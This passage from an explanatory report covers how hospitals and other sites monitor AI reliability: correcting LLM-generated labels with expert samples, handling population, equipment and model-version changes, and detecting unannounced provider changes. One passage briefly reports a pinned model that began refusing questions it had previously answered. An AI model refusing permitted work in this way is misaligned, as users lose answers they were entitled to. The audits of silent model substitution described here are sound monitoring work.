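If a judge matches the experts 86% of the time, its 10,000 labels improve the estimate's precision only as much as about 40 extra expert reviews would. If it matches them 96% of the time, the labels help as much as about 550 extra reviews. If the first judge had the same 10-point bias but disagreed with the experts on more than about 34 of the 200 answers, the combined estimate would be less precise than the experts' alone. A refinement of the method prevents most of this loss of precision by giving the machine labels less weight when they are poor.

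Rare events remain difficult to estimate because a small expert sample can miss the model's errors. The ward could have a language model read the charts of all 900 stays without an alert to look for missed events, while experts check a random 90. If the model and the experts agreed on all 90, the formula would give a margin of error close to zero for the correction. By the 3/n rule, however, the model could still be wrong about 3.3% of charts, or 30 of the 900, which is more than the 16 events the alert missed. The hospital would need experts to read more charts, especially those the model marked as events, and would need to weight the results by each chart's probability of review.

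Using several language models to label reports may reduce mistakes. In *A Multi-Agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2026), Flanders, Peng and colleagues had nine models read radiology reports for 29,766 head scans from 14 hospitals to check a commercial tool that detects brain haemorrhage. Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o were the best individually. The researchers concluded that a group of open models gave more consistent and reliable labels than any single one. A group of the best three did about as well as all nine, so a hospital can avoid most of the computing. Newer models may read reports better.

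Language models, like Stanford's five networks, can agree and still be wrong, because they can all misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way. They can also read a report correctly when the radiologist was wrong. If the experts who check the sample look only at the report, prediction-powered inference will correct for the models' reading mistakes but not for the radiologist's mistakes. To measure whether the AI was right about the patient, the experts need to see the scan and, where possible, what happened later.

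Each site also needs its own expert sample. The American College of Radiology notes that reports differ greatly between institutions and radiologists. Suppose a language model mislabels 2% of haemorrhages across a registry but 15% at one hospital whose radiologists write in an unusual style. Correcting that hospital's results with the registry-wide error rate would leave most of the error in place, and its AI could look faulty on a funnel plot only because the labels were wrong. The hospital should repeat the expert sample every reporting period, because last year's correction is valid only if the language model still makes the same mistakes.

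## Changes in population, equipment and practice

A reliability profile describes cases a site has already handled. It goes out of date when the mix of patients changes, the site replaces its equipment or staff change how they work. Different changes make different figures wrong, so a site that knows what has changed can often keep part of the old profile.

### Four kinds of change

When the mix of cases changes, the proportions of different kinds of patient shift, but the system performs as before on each kind. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* calls this a subgroup shift. It is hard to detect because sites often don't record the features that define the subgroups. Suppose oncology grows from 10% to 40% of stays at the ward alert's hospital, while general medicine and surgery shrink to 30% each. Because the alert catches only 30% of events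 in oncology, its overall sensitivity falls from 60% to 51%.

A change in the event rate makes the event more or less common without changing what events or non-events look like in the system's inputs. In *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (2025), Guan, Bates and Zhou give the example of a model trained when a disease was rare and used during an outbreak.

A change in measurement changes the system's inputs for the same patient. If the ward's new monitors record higher breathing rates than the old ones did, scores will rise even though patients are no sicker.

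Finally, the relation between inputs and outcomes can change, so the same inputs indicate a different risk. For example, *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* warns that a model trained on COVID-19 patients before vaccination would dangerously overestimate the risk of death for patients after vaccination.

The next table applies each change to one month on the ward. It assumes the model predicts a 24% risk for every flagged stay and a 1.8% risk for every other stay. The last row repeats the earlier example of a new infection without the usual warning signs.

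| Change | Events | Correct and false alerts | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV | Observed-to-expected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 24 and 76 | 60% | 92% | 24% | 1.0 |
| Mix: oncology grows to 40% of stays | 37 | 19 and 81 | 51% | 92% | 19% | 0.9 |
| Event rate doubles | 80 | 48 and 73 | 60% | 92% | 40% | 1.8 |
| Measurement: new monitors raise scores | 40 | 28 and 152 | 70% | 84% | 16% | 0.7 |
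| Relation: new infection | 40 | 12 and 88 | 30% | 91% | 12% | 1.0 |

After the change in mix, the figures for each department are still right, and the hospital can recalculate the totals from the new shares. After the change in event rate, sensitivity, specificity and AUROC are still right, but the PPV and the calibration are wrong. After the change to new monitors, every figure that depends on the threshold is wrong, but the AUROC is still right if the order of the scores is unchanged. A change in the relation can make any figure wrong. In the last row, the observed-to-expected ratio is still 1, although sensitivity has halved.

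Several of these changes can happen together. Guan and colleagues describe a study of seven models that predicted acute kidney injury over nine years. The models still ranked patients well, but their probabilities became less accurate because both the event rate and the relation between inputs and outcomes changed. *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma* reports that staff had to switch off a widely used sepsis alert during the COVID-19 pandemic because it could not adapt to the new patients.

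The way a site measures outcomes can also change. For example, in Zhang and Esposito's study of an AI job interviewer, a stricter reviewer made the system's improvement look smaller than it was.

### Breast screening in the UK

An outdated threshold caused problems in a UK trial of a Google system that reads mammograms (breast X-rays). In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested whether the system could replace the second of the two people who normally read each mammogram. Each reader decides whether to recall the woman for further tests, and a panel settles disagreements.

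The researchers first ran the system on past mammograms from 115,973 women at five National Health Service (NHS) screening services, mostly from 2015 and 2016. They followed the women for 39 months, long enough to include cancers found at the next screening three years later. The original screening had found 876 of the 2,001 cancers identified over that period.

| | AI | First human reader |
|---|---|---|
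| Sensitivity | 54.1% | 43.7% |
| Specificity | 94.3% | 95.2% |
| Recall rate | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 9.3 | 7.5 |

The sensitivities look low because of the long follow-up. When the researchers counted only cancers found at the original screening, the AI's sensitivity was 91%. It also flagged a quarter of the interval cancers. In a simulation, using the AI as the second reader cut reading time by 32% and increased the number of cancers found by at least 17.7%, but it gave the panels 60% more readings.

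These totals depend on the mix of first-time and returning attenders. The AI recalled 7.1% of first-time attenders, and the first reader recalled 11.8%. The reported figures imply that the AI recalled about 6.4% of returning women and the first reader about 4.5%. First-time attenders made up 14% of the women in the study. If they made up more than about 30%, the AI would recall fewer women overall than the first reader, even if both read mammograms exactly as before.

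The AI's recall rate also varied by machine. It was 6.3% for 77,840 women examined on an older Hologic model and 10.9% for 4,692 examined on a newer one, the Selenia Dimensions. The women or the screening services may also have differed, so the machine may not explain the whole gap.

The live trial began in November 2023 and covered 9,266 women at 12 sites run by two London services. The AI ran silently. The researchers had used data from 2016 to set a threshold for each service. After about two weeks, they saw that the AI would have recalled far too many women, so they raised both thresholds.

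| | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI recall rate, first threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First reader, same period | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| AI recall rate, new threshold | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| First reader, same period | 4.7% | 4.7% |

The target was an AI recall rate no more than 2 percentage points above the first reader's. Service 1 just met it, but Service 2 was still more than 5 points above. Kelly and colleagues suggest several causes for the original error, including newer machines, a different mix of cases and human readers who had become more reluctant to recall women. The AI ranked mammograms as well as before, with an AUROC for individual breasts of 0.98 in both the old and the new data, so the problem was the threshold.

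The researchers used recall rates to adjust the thresholds because outcomes were not yet available after two weeks. Even if outcomes had been available immediately, there would have been too few cancers to measure sensitivity precisely in that time. The whole trial included only 73 cancers, and a sensitivity of 90% measured on 73 cancers has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. The 1,358 women whom Service 1 screened under the first threshold were enough to measure its recall rate to within 1.7 percentage points. But the recall rate doesn't show how many cancers a higher threshold would miss.

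Checking the AI on each group of women takes even longer. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within 5 percentage points would take 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in each group. At the live trial's cancer rate, that means screening about 19,000 to 25,000 women per group.

### Thresholds set on the wrong machine

The Swedish study *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* (Schurz, Solander and colleagues, 2025) measured the potential harm from setting an AI system's threshold on unsuitable data. The researchers deliberately set the thresholds of three systems on such data and compared the results with those from a threshold set on representative data.

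| Threshold set on | Used on | Change in cancers detected | Change in false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philips machines | GE machines | 13% to 33% fewer | 39% to 78% fewer |
| GE machines | Philips machines | 11% to 33% more | 63% to 442% more |
| Women aged 40 to 49 | Women of all screening ages | 19% to 36% more | 130% to 232% more |
| Women without the densest breasts | All women | 6% to 7% more | 27% to 35% more |

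A breast-screening service that replaced Philips machines with GE machines and kept the AI's threshold could miss up to a third of the cancers it would otherwise have found. Its recall rate would also fall, which managers might welcome. Leaving out women with the densest breasts barely changed the AUROC but shifted the threshold enough to increase false positives by about 30%. Schurz and colleagues recommend recalibrating after any change of screening equipment.

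Recalibration does not always solve the problem. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran one commercial system on 22,673 Swiss mammograms from three types of machine. The median score for women with screen-detected cancer was 75 on Siemens machines, 74 on GE machines and 28 on Philips machines. With a threshold of 23 for all machines, the AI flagged 18.6% of mammograms. When the researchers chose the best threshold for each machine, it flagged 12.7% and had slightly higher overall sensitivity.

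On the Philips machines, the separate threshold raised the AI's sensitivity from 66% to 77%, but radiologists working without AI reached 94%. That group included only 35 cancers. The researchers chose and tested the thresholds on the same women, which usually makes results look better than they would on new cases. They conclude that a programme may have to stop using the AI on some machines, even though the vendor had licensed it for all three.

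In Sweden, all three AI systems ranked Philips images better than GE images. Philips machines are therefore not a problem for AI in general, and a site has to test its own combination of system and machine.

### Seven hospitals in Toronto

In Toronto, a change in how often doctors ordered blood tests affected a model more than a new version of a test did. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, studied 143,049 general medicine patients at seven hospitals between 2010 and 2020. Each day, their model predicted whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. For each change, they compared the distribution of the model's outputs on the original and new data, then used the recorded deaths to measure any harm.

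| Change tested | Shift in the model's outputs | Effect on AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Model from community hospitals used in academic hospitals | Yes | Down 0.05 for patients aged 65 or older |
| Model from academic hospitals used in community hospitals | No | – |
| More sensitive troponin test (for heart damage) at two hospitals | No | – |
| Different number of BNP tests (for heart failure) at one hospital | Yes | Down 0.12 for respiratory disease and 0.26 for diseases of the nervous system |
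| Different number of D-dimer tests (for blood clots) at the same hospital | Yes | Down 0.12 for respiratory disease and 0.16 for digestive disease |
| COVID-19 pandemic | Only around April 2020 | – |

The researchers also found shifts for patients under 65 and for those admitted from nursing homes or other hospitals, but not between men and women. They compared many diagnosis groups, so chance may account for part of the largest falls.

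Subasri and colleagues then simulated updating the model from March 2019 to August 2020. Updating it when the outputs shifted worked better than updating it at fixed intervals. The best results came from updates every 120 days using the previous 60 days of data. Training for longer made the model forget earlier patterns and fit the recent data too closely. The researchers say other hospitals would need to find their own settings.

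The study reports that during the pandemic, the updated model's AUROC was 0.44 higher than the unchanged model's, an implausibly large difference. Even if the updated model had ranked patients perfectly, the unchanged one would have had an AUROC of only 0.56, although the original model had scored between 0.75 and 0.87 in the main diagnosis groups. The study supports updating after a shift, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

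### How much old data to keep

A site that measures reliability has to decide how many months of results to combine. Combining more months gives more events and less random error, but the system may have performed differently when the older results were recorded.

Suppose the ward has e events a month, its sensitivity is p, and the sensitivity drifts steadily by d a month. The hospital averages the last m months, which contain e × m events. The random error in that average has a variance of:

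p(1 − p) ÷ (e × m)

The average describes the middle of the window, m/2 months ago. Since then, sensitivity has drifted by d × m/2, so the estimate is out of date by that amount. The total squared error is the variance plus the square of this lag:

total = p(1 − p) ÷ (e × m) + d² × m² ÷ 4

The first part shrinks as the window gets longer, and the second part grows. The total is smallest where its slope with respect to m is zero:

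−p(1 − p) ÷ (e × m²) + d² × m ÷ 2 = 0

Rearranging gives:

m³ = 2p(1 − p) ÷ (e × d²)

With a sensitivity of 60%, 40 events a month and a drift of 1 percentage point a month, the best window length, m, is about five months, because m³ = 0.48 ÷ 0.004 = 120.

| Window | Events | Random error (standard error) | Error from lag | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 40 | 7.7 points | 0.5 points | 7.8 points |
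| 3 months | 120 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.7 |
| 5 months | 200 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| 12 months | 480 | 2.2 | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| 24 months | 960 | 1.6 | 12.0 | 12.1 |

Any window between three and eight months gives nearly the same accuracy. A two-year window gives the worst estimate despite having the narrowest confidence interval, because the interval doesn't account for the lag.

Because the formula contains a cube root, the best window changes proportionally less than the number of events. A hospital with 4 events a month should use a window of about 11 months, and a hospital group with 400 should use a little over two months. Even with an 11-month window, the small hospital's combined error would be about 9 points.

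In practice, the hospital doesn't know the rate of drift. If it compared the first and second halves of a year, its estimate of the monthly drift would have a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so it could hardly distinguish a drift of 1 point from none. It can instead calculate the window for a range of plausible rates. A drift of half a point a month gives a window of about eight months, and a drift of 2 points a month gives about three. Five months is a reasonable compromise.

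### Expiry dates and re-testing

The window formula assumes gradual drift, but new equipment can change reliability suddenly. Suppose an upgrade lowers the ward alert's true sensitivity from 60% to 50% in one day. The next table compares what four rules would show on average.

| Rule | Estimate after 1 month | Estimate after 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed expiry: the profile is valid for 12 months | 60% | 60% |
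| Rolling window: use the last 5 months | 58% | 50% |
| Down-weighting: a result loses half its weight every 1.7 months | 57% | 51% |
| Re-testing: discard all results from before the upgrade | 50%, give or take 15 points | 50%, give or take 7 points |

A fixed expiry date is simple and forces a new test even if nobody has noticed a change, but the date is hard to choose. Guan and colleagues cite a study in Maryland in which models predicting death in hospital remained effective for more than a year after training, then gradually declined. Equipment changes at irregular intervals. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) traced the software on 26 Hologic machines from 2011 to 2024, and found that some versions were in use for only one or two years and another for ten. A one-year expiry date would have forced many tests in those ten years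 with no software change to justify them, and a new version installed the day after a test could have gone unchecked for a year.

A rolling window adjusts to gradual drift even if nobody notices it, but it mixes results from before and after a sudden change. Down-weighting older results has the same weakness. With the 1.7-month half-life in the table, the average result is about 2.5 months old and the estimate is as precise as one based on about 200 events, which matches the precision of the five-month window. The two methods are equally accurate under steady drift. Down-weighting responds slightly faster to a sudden change, but it never removes old results completely. A rolling window is also easier to explain to staff, who can count the cases in it.

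Re-testing removes the old results at once but leaves few events to analyse in the first months. In this example, the typical error from re-testing is slightly smaller than the rolling window's after one month, and the advantage grows in the second. Re-testing works only if the people who monitor the AI hear about the change. An audit by Mackenzie and colleagues of 498 mammography machines across the UK found up to seven software versions in use for a single model. Manufacturers' notes on new versions are not always complete, and a site sometimes can't reverse an upgrade that turns out to harm the AI's performance. The audit did not test any AI system, so it doesn't show how many of the differences between versions matter.

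The ward could combine the rules by using a five-month rolling window, restarting it after any known change to equipment, laboratory tests or treatment, and letting the profile expire after a year if nobody has renewed it. The hospital needs to keep the records from before each restart so it can compare this winter with last winter, since a seasonal change can look like a lasting one in a five-month window.

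The hospital can also keep more of the old results if it knows what kind of change has happened. After the oncology expansion, it could multiply each department's old results by that department's new number of stays, without waiting for new events. It should still check new cases, because the additional oncology patients may differ from the earlier ones.

### When a new threshold or recalibration is enough

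If the event rate is the only thing that has changed, the site can correct every probability with one multiplication:

new odds = old odds × (new event odds ÷ old event odds)

When the ward's event rate doubles from 4% to 8%, the odds of an event rise by a factor of (0.08 ÷ 0.92) ÷ (0.04 ÷ 0.96), or 2.09. A predicted risk of 24% becomes 40%, which matches the new PPV. A risk of 1.8% becomes 3.6%, which matches the share of unflagged patients who now deteriorate.

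Moving the threshold can have the same effect on decisions as correcting the probabilities. If nurses should visit every patient with a risk of at least 20%, the hospital can recalibrate and use a threshold of 20%, or leave the probabilities alone and lower the threshold to 10.7%. Recalibrating is better if staff see the probabilities, because a new threshold doesn't correct them. Recalibrating separately for each machine would also give a score the same meaning on all of them. Blum and colleagues warn that radiologists who read images from different machines may dismiss a suspicious finding because its score is low, not realising that one machine produces lower scores for everyone.

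Both remedies work only if the system still ranks cases well. In the London trial it did, so a higher threshold was a sensible response to the excess recalls. On the Swiss Philips machines, a new threshold improved the results, but the AI still performed far worse than the radiologists. After the new infection, the ward could likewise lower the threshold until the alert caught 60% of events again, but nurses would have to answer many more false alerts. Kelly and colleagues expect new thresholds to compensate for moderate drift, but think that a substantial change in how machines produce images may require retraining. Until the system is retrained, a site can stop using it on the affected machine or patient group.

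At a site without outcome records, moving the threshold to bring the number of alerts back to normal is reasonable after a change in measurement that raises all scores alike, but it is a mistake if the event rate has risen. When the ward's event rate doubles, the system raises 121 alerts a month instead of 100, and 48 of them are correct instead of 24. A higher threshold would bring the number back to 100, but the ward would lose some correct alerts when more patients need them. Before changing the threshold, the hospital should review a random sample of cases to find out whether the extra alerts are false.

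After the hospital moves the threshold, it needs new figures for sensitivity, specificity and PPV. If it stored every score, it can calculate them immediately by applying the new threshold to cases recorded since the change.

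## Changes of model version

When the ward alert's vendor installs a new version, the hospital's existing outcome records all come from the old one. The PPV of 24% applies only to the old version, because the new version may flag different patients.

A new version with a better average score from the vendor can still be worse for some patients. A new version also may not improve overall. *The Moving Target* (2026) made 40 comparisons between successive generations of open chat models on tests of trustworthiness. Scores rose or fell by an average of 8 percentage points, compared with about 2 expected from chance alone if the scores were independent. Declines made up 47.5% of the changes.

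### What counts as a new version

Any change that can alter an output creates a new version for monitoring purposes, even if the model keeps its name.

| Part | Example of a change | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The vendor retrains the ward alert on recent patients | Scores change for everyone, by different amounts |
| Prompt (standing instructions sent with each request) | A company tells its staff assistant to answer in two sentences | Answers leave out exceptions |
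| Retrieval source (documents the system searches before answering) | The company uploads a new leave policy beside the old one | The assistant quotes the wrong policy |
| Threshold | The hospital lowers the score that triggers an alert | More correct alerts and more false ones |
| Serving software (the programs that run the model) | The provider compresses the model to save money | Some answers change, with no obvious pattern |

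*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from 2025 in which the model itself was not at fault. The chatbot Grok had three incidents on the social network X after someone changed its prompt. At Anthropic, infrastructure bugs degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them, and at their peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

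A new version can also answer in the wrong format. In a small manual test, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that one Claude model wrote JavaScript when the prompt asked for Python and another wrapped its output in extra data. A reviewer might mark such an answer correct, but the program that uses it would fail.

### Comparing two versions on the same cases

The quickest way to measure the effect of a change is to run the new version on stored cases whose outcomes the site already knows. Suppose the ward does this with 300 past events.

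| | New version catches | New version misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version catches | 165 | 15 | 180 |
| Old version misses | 30 | 90 | 120 |
| Total | 195 | 105 | 300 |

McNemar's test uses only the 45 events on which the versions disagree. If they were equally sensitive, each disagreement would be as likely to favour one as the other. The test statistic is:

z = (30 − 15) ÷ √(30 + 15) = 2.24

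A value beyond 1.96 in either direction would occur by chance about 5% of the time, so the improvement is probably real. Sensitivity rises from 60% to 65%, and the 95% interval for the gain is 0.7 to 9.3 percentage points.

Yet the new version misses 15 patients whom the old one caught, or about two a month. The hospital should find out who they are. Suppose 100 of the 300 events were in surgery, and the new version missed 12 of them that the old one caught and caught 3 that the old one missed. Sensitivity in surgery would have fallen by 9 percentage points, while sensitivity across the whole hospital rose by 5.

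Comparing two periods would need far more events, because each period has different patients and one may simply have harder cases. In a paired comparison, both versions face the same patients, and the 255 events on which they agree add nothing to the difference. For a 5% one-sided false-alarm rate and 80% power, the number of events is:

n = [1.645 × √d + 0.842 × √(d − g²)]² ÷ g²

Here d is the share of events on which the versions disagree, 0.15, and g is the gain, 0.05. The result is about 370 events, which the ward would log in nine months. Comparing two periods would take 1,159 events in each, or almost five years in total. The reduction is smaller when the versions disagree more often. If the new version had gained 100 events and lost 85, the net gain would still be 15, but z would be only 1.1.

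The hospital also has to replay cases without events, since a version that flagged everybody would catch all 300 events. If the new version's scores tend to be higher, the old threshold will produce more alerts, and the gain in sensitivity may come from that alone. For a fair comparison, the hospital can choose a threshold for the new version that gives the same number of alerts as before.

### When a replay misleads

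A replay is valid only if the new version gets the inputs that were available at the time and the old version did not affect which outcomes the site recorded. The old ward alert affected them. Suppose the two versions are equally good, each catching 24 of 40 events, and 21 of those are the same events. Treatment after the old version's alerts prevents 8 of the 24 events it caught, including 7 that the new version would also have caught. The records then contain 32 events, of which the old version caught 16 (50%) and the new one catches 17 (53%), so the new version looks better even though the two are equally good.

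Selective checking causes a similar problem. If the ward reviewed only flagged patients, it would know about the 15 losses but not the 30 events that the old version missed and the new one catches.

Old inputs may also be incomplete or include laboratory results that arrived after the original prediction. An assistant that searches today's documents could answer last year's question with a policy that did not yet exist. In a conversation, the user's second message depends on the first answer, so a replay is reliable only until the new answer differs from the old one. If the developer trained the new version on the stored cases, or the site used them to adjust the prompt, the result will be too favourable.

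Language models add another difficulty because they can answer the same question differently each time. An early study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou found large changes on several tasks between the March and June 2023 versions of the models behind ChatGPT. The study also measured how often a single version's answers changed between runs, which *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) gives as 2.8% and 7.0%. At those rates, between 8 and 21 of 300 replayed answers would change without any change of version. A site should therefore run both versions several times on each case before it concludes that a correct answer has been lost.

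### Silent running, staged release and rollback

Silent running avoids the need to reconstruct old inputs. The old version stays in use while the new one silently scores the same live patients. When both versions flag a patient, or neither does, they are both right or both wrong. Reviewers can therefore determine which version is better by reading only the charts on which the versions disagree.

The ward would need about nine months of silent running to collect 370 events, and the vendor might have released another version by then. A practical compromise is to replay stored cases and then run the new version silently for a month. A month is long enough to notice a missing laboratory feed or a rise in alerts from 100 to 150. The silent run can't show how nurses will respond to the new alerts, and the old version's alerts continue to change outcomes during the test.

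In a staged release, the hospital then switches a small random share of patients to the new version. If that share is a tenth of stays, the hospital would see about four events a month among them, too few to measure sensitivity. But a version with 65% sensitivity would miss all four only 1.5% of the time, so missing all four would be a good reason to stop. A staged release mainly limits harm. If sensitivity had fallen from 60% to 30%, a full release would miss 12 more patients in the first month, while a one-tenth release would miss about one more.

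Version pinning means asking the provider for one fixed version instead of whichever is newest. The site also has to keep its own prompt, documents and threshold unchanged. Pinning protects a site from harmful updates and gives outcome records time to build up, but a locked model's performance can still deteriorate, as Feng and colleagues pointed out in 2022.

Rollback means returning to the old version when the new one performs badly. The hospital needs to keep the old prompt, documents and threshold, and decide beforehand what result would trigger a rollback, such as 18 or fewer catches in the first 40 events. The old version must also still be available, which is often up to the provider.

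### Carrying old evidence over

After a full release, the ward has few results for the new version and a year of results for the old one. It could count each old event as a fraction of a new one. With a weight of 0.2, the old version's 288 catches in 480 events would count as 57.6 in 96. If the new version catches 26 of its first 40 events, the combined estimate is 83.6/136, or 61%, with a margin of about 8 points. The 40 new events alone would give 65%, with a margin of about 15 points.

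The borrowed results are most harmful when the new version is bad. Suppose its true sensitivity is 40% and it catches 16 of the first 40 cases. The combined estimate is 73.6/136, or 54%, with an interval from 46% to 62%. That interval excludes the true value, and a hospital that required 50% would conclude that the new version was probably good enough. After six months at the same rate, the estimate would still be 46%.

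The right weight depends on how much versions usually differ. If τ is the standard deviation of the change in sensitivity from one version to the next, n old events are worth this many new ones:

equivalent new events = p(1 − p) ÷ [τ² + p(1 − p)/n]

For a minor update with τ at 3 points, the ward's 480 old events carry as much information as about 170 new ones. The average shift of 8 points in open chat models' benchmark scores corresponds to a τ of roughly 10 points, which reduces the equivalent to only 23 new events. A weight of 0.2 would then be about four times too high, because it would count the old events as 96 new ones. Chatbot benchmarks are a poor guide to a ward alert, but they show that a version change can quickly make a year of evidence much less informative.

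Running the new version on stored cases usually preserves more evidence than borrowing the old version's results, because the outcomes of those cases are already known. A hospital that also borrows old results should record the new version's own figures alongside those that combine both versions, and use only the new version's figures to test for deterioration or decide whether to remove a human check.

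### How long general-purpose models last

Companies that build assistants on general-purpose models depend on the provider's timetable for releasing and retiring models. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists earliest possible retirement dates six to ten weeks apart for the five Claude Opus models from 4.6 to 5.5, which suggests a new Opus about every eight weeks in 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, with four releases in between, or about one every seven weeks, according to the dates in endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models*.

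A site doesn't have to adopt every release, so the lifetime of each model matters more than the time between releases. The next table shows a hypothetical case in which the ward alert ran on one of these models from its release day, with 40 events a month and 60% sensitivity.

| Model | In service | Notice of the end | Events recorded | Margin for sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 to 30 November 2026 | 2 months | 560 | 4 points |
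| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 to 11 December 2026 | 6 months | 640 | 4 points |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August to 8 October 2026 | No earlier entry in the release notes | 74 | 11 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October to 15 December 2026 | 2 weeks | 83 | 11 points |

The ward needs about nine months to measure sensitivity to within 5 points. It could do that with a pinned Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5, but not with either Gemini model or if it always moved to the newest release. A small hospital with 4 events a month would record only about eight events in the lifetime of Gemini 4 Argon. For an assistant that answers staff questions, reliability is much easier to measure before the version changes. If reviewers mark 200 answers a week and 90% are right, two weeks are enough for a margin of 3 points.

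Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models, three months for specialised ones and sometimes only about two weeks for previews, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timetable. Its October 2026 notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave three months. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on both models before switching. Any of these periods is long enough for a site to replay its past cases, if it has kept them.

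Requests to a retired Claude model fail, which a site will notice at once. Google instead redirects requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the assistant keeps working, but on a different model. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* reproduces Google's notice that requests for Gemini 4 Argon will go to Gemini 4 Carbon from 15 December. Google also offers model names that always point to a recent model, and it moved gemini-flash-latest to a new model in both January and May 2026. A log that records only the requested name would mix the results of different models.

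### Detecting changes that nobody announces

Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared versions that carried different labels. A change is harder to notice when the provider keeps the same label. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, 2025) monitored 189 endpoints, each a model offered by one provider. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" and asked for one token, a word or part of a word, in reply. They also requested the probabilities of the most likely tokens, which fluctuate around a stable average if the model hasn't changed. They raised an alarm only if the average of 24 readings differed from the average of the previous 24 by far more than usual.

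From 1.7 million responses, the researchers identified 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 a year per endpoint. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which many companies host because anyone can download them. The researchers found none on the 19 OpenAI endpoints. No provider confirmed a particular change, although Nebius AI said it made changes regularly. The method costs about 14 cents a year for a model priced like GPT-4.1, but only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach returned the probabilities it needs.

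Chauvin and colleagues' 2026 method needs only the text of the reply. It searches for short prompts on which two first tokens are almost tied, so the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie and make the same token appear every time. If the model is unchanged, three replies to one tied prompt will match about a quarter of the time, but the chance of three matching replies on each of five independent prompts is about 1 in 1,000. The researchers checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on 8. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, showing that the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different one.

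A provider could also send only some requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for this by running its own copy of the advertised model and measuring how unlikely that copy would be to produce each reply. It adjusts for settings that shift all the replies together, then counts the replies that remain highly unusual. The researchers tested it with 143,955 responses, including some from 26 endpoints they considered honest. With 200 requests per audit, false alarms occurred in at most 6.9% of audits of any honest endpoint. When the substitute answered 10% of requests, the audit detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. The audit almost never detected it in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform. Under the same conditions, it detected that release 69% of the time when another provider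 served it. The method requires the advertised model's weights, so it can't check Claude or GPT.

Pinning a version does not rule out changes in the model's behavior. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) repeated a test in June and August 2026 under one model identifier. One measured bias halved, a related one did not change, and the model began refusing two questions it had answered before. A single summary score could have hidden these differences. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) found a strong effect in all eight runs on a dated GPT-4o version in May and none in eight identical runs in June. The researchers infer an unannounced update, which is plausible, but eight results of exactly zero could also come from a fault in the test.

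These methods show that behaviour has changed, but not whether reliability has fallen. After an alarm, a site can replay its stored cases and compare the new answers with both the logged answers and the known outcomes. If it replays a fixed set every week, it can also detect changes that affect its own work but not the reply to "x".

### Predetermined change control plans

Medical devices have stricter rules. According to Feng and colleagues, the FDA in 2022 required manufacturers to leave an algorithm unchanged after approval. It now also allows a predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer gets permission for specified updates in advance. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* lists the plan's three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their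 impact. An update that follows the plan needs no new submission. The plan does not permit new medical uses, unrestricted replacement of the model or unsupervised learning after release.

The EU's AI Act has a similar exception for changes that a provider defines at the first assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the law doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be.

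A predetermined change control plan is useful to a hospital only if the hospital can find out what may change and when. The FDA recommends that public summaries describe the planned changes, the tests, the performance an update must reach and how the manufacturer will inform users, according to *Predetermined Change Control Plans*. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026), a study in JAMA Health Forum, found that 43 (5.4%) of 794 AI devices authorised between 2023 and 2025 had a plan. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) gives details of the study.

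| Public information | Share of plans |
|---|---|
| List of changes | 90% |
| Protocol for changes | 83% |
| How users will be notified | 74% |
| Impact assessment | 72% |

Among the plans that described notification, 70% relied on labelling or instructions for use, and 30% included direct correspondence. So only about ten of the 794 devices have a published plan to write to customers. Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake of plans a missed opportunity for improving devices. The 751 devices without any plan can still change, because manufacturers can submit an update for a new review, and a hospital has to learn of those updates too.

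Fibresolve helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (lung scarring with no known cause) from chest scans. Its second version is an example of a change that a plan can allow. The first version used only the scan, and the second also uses age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a patient can breathe out. Its maker compared the two versions on stored data from the same 300 patients in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026).

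| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
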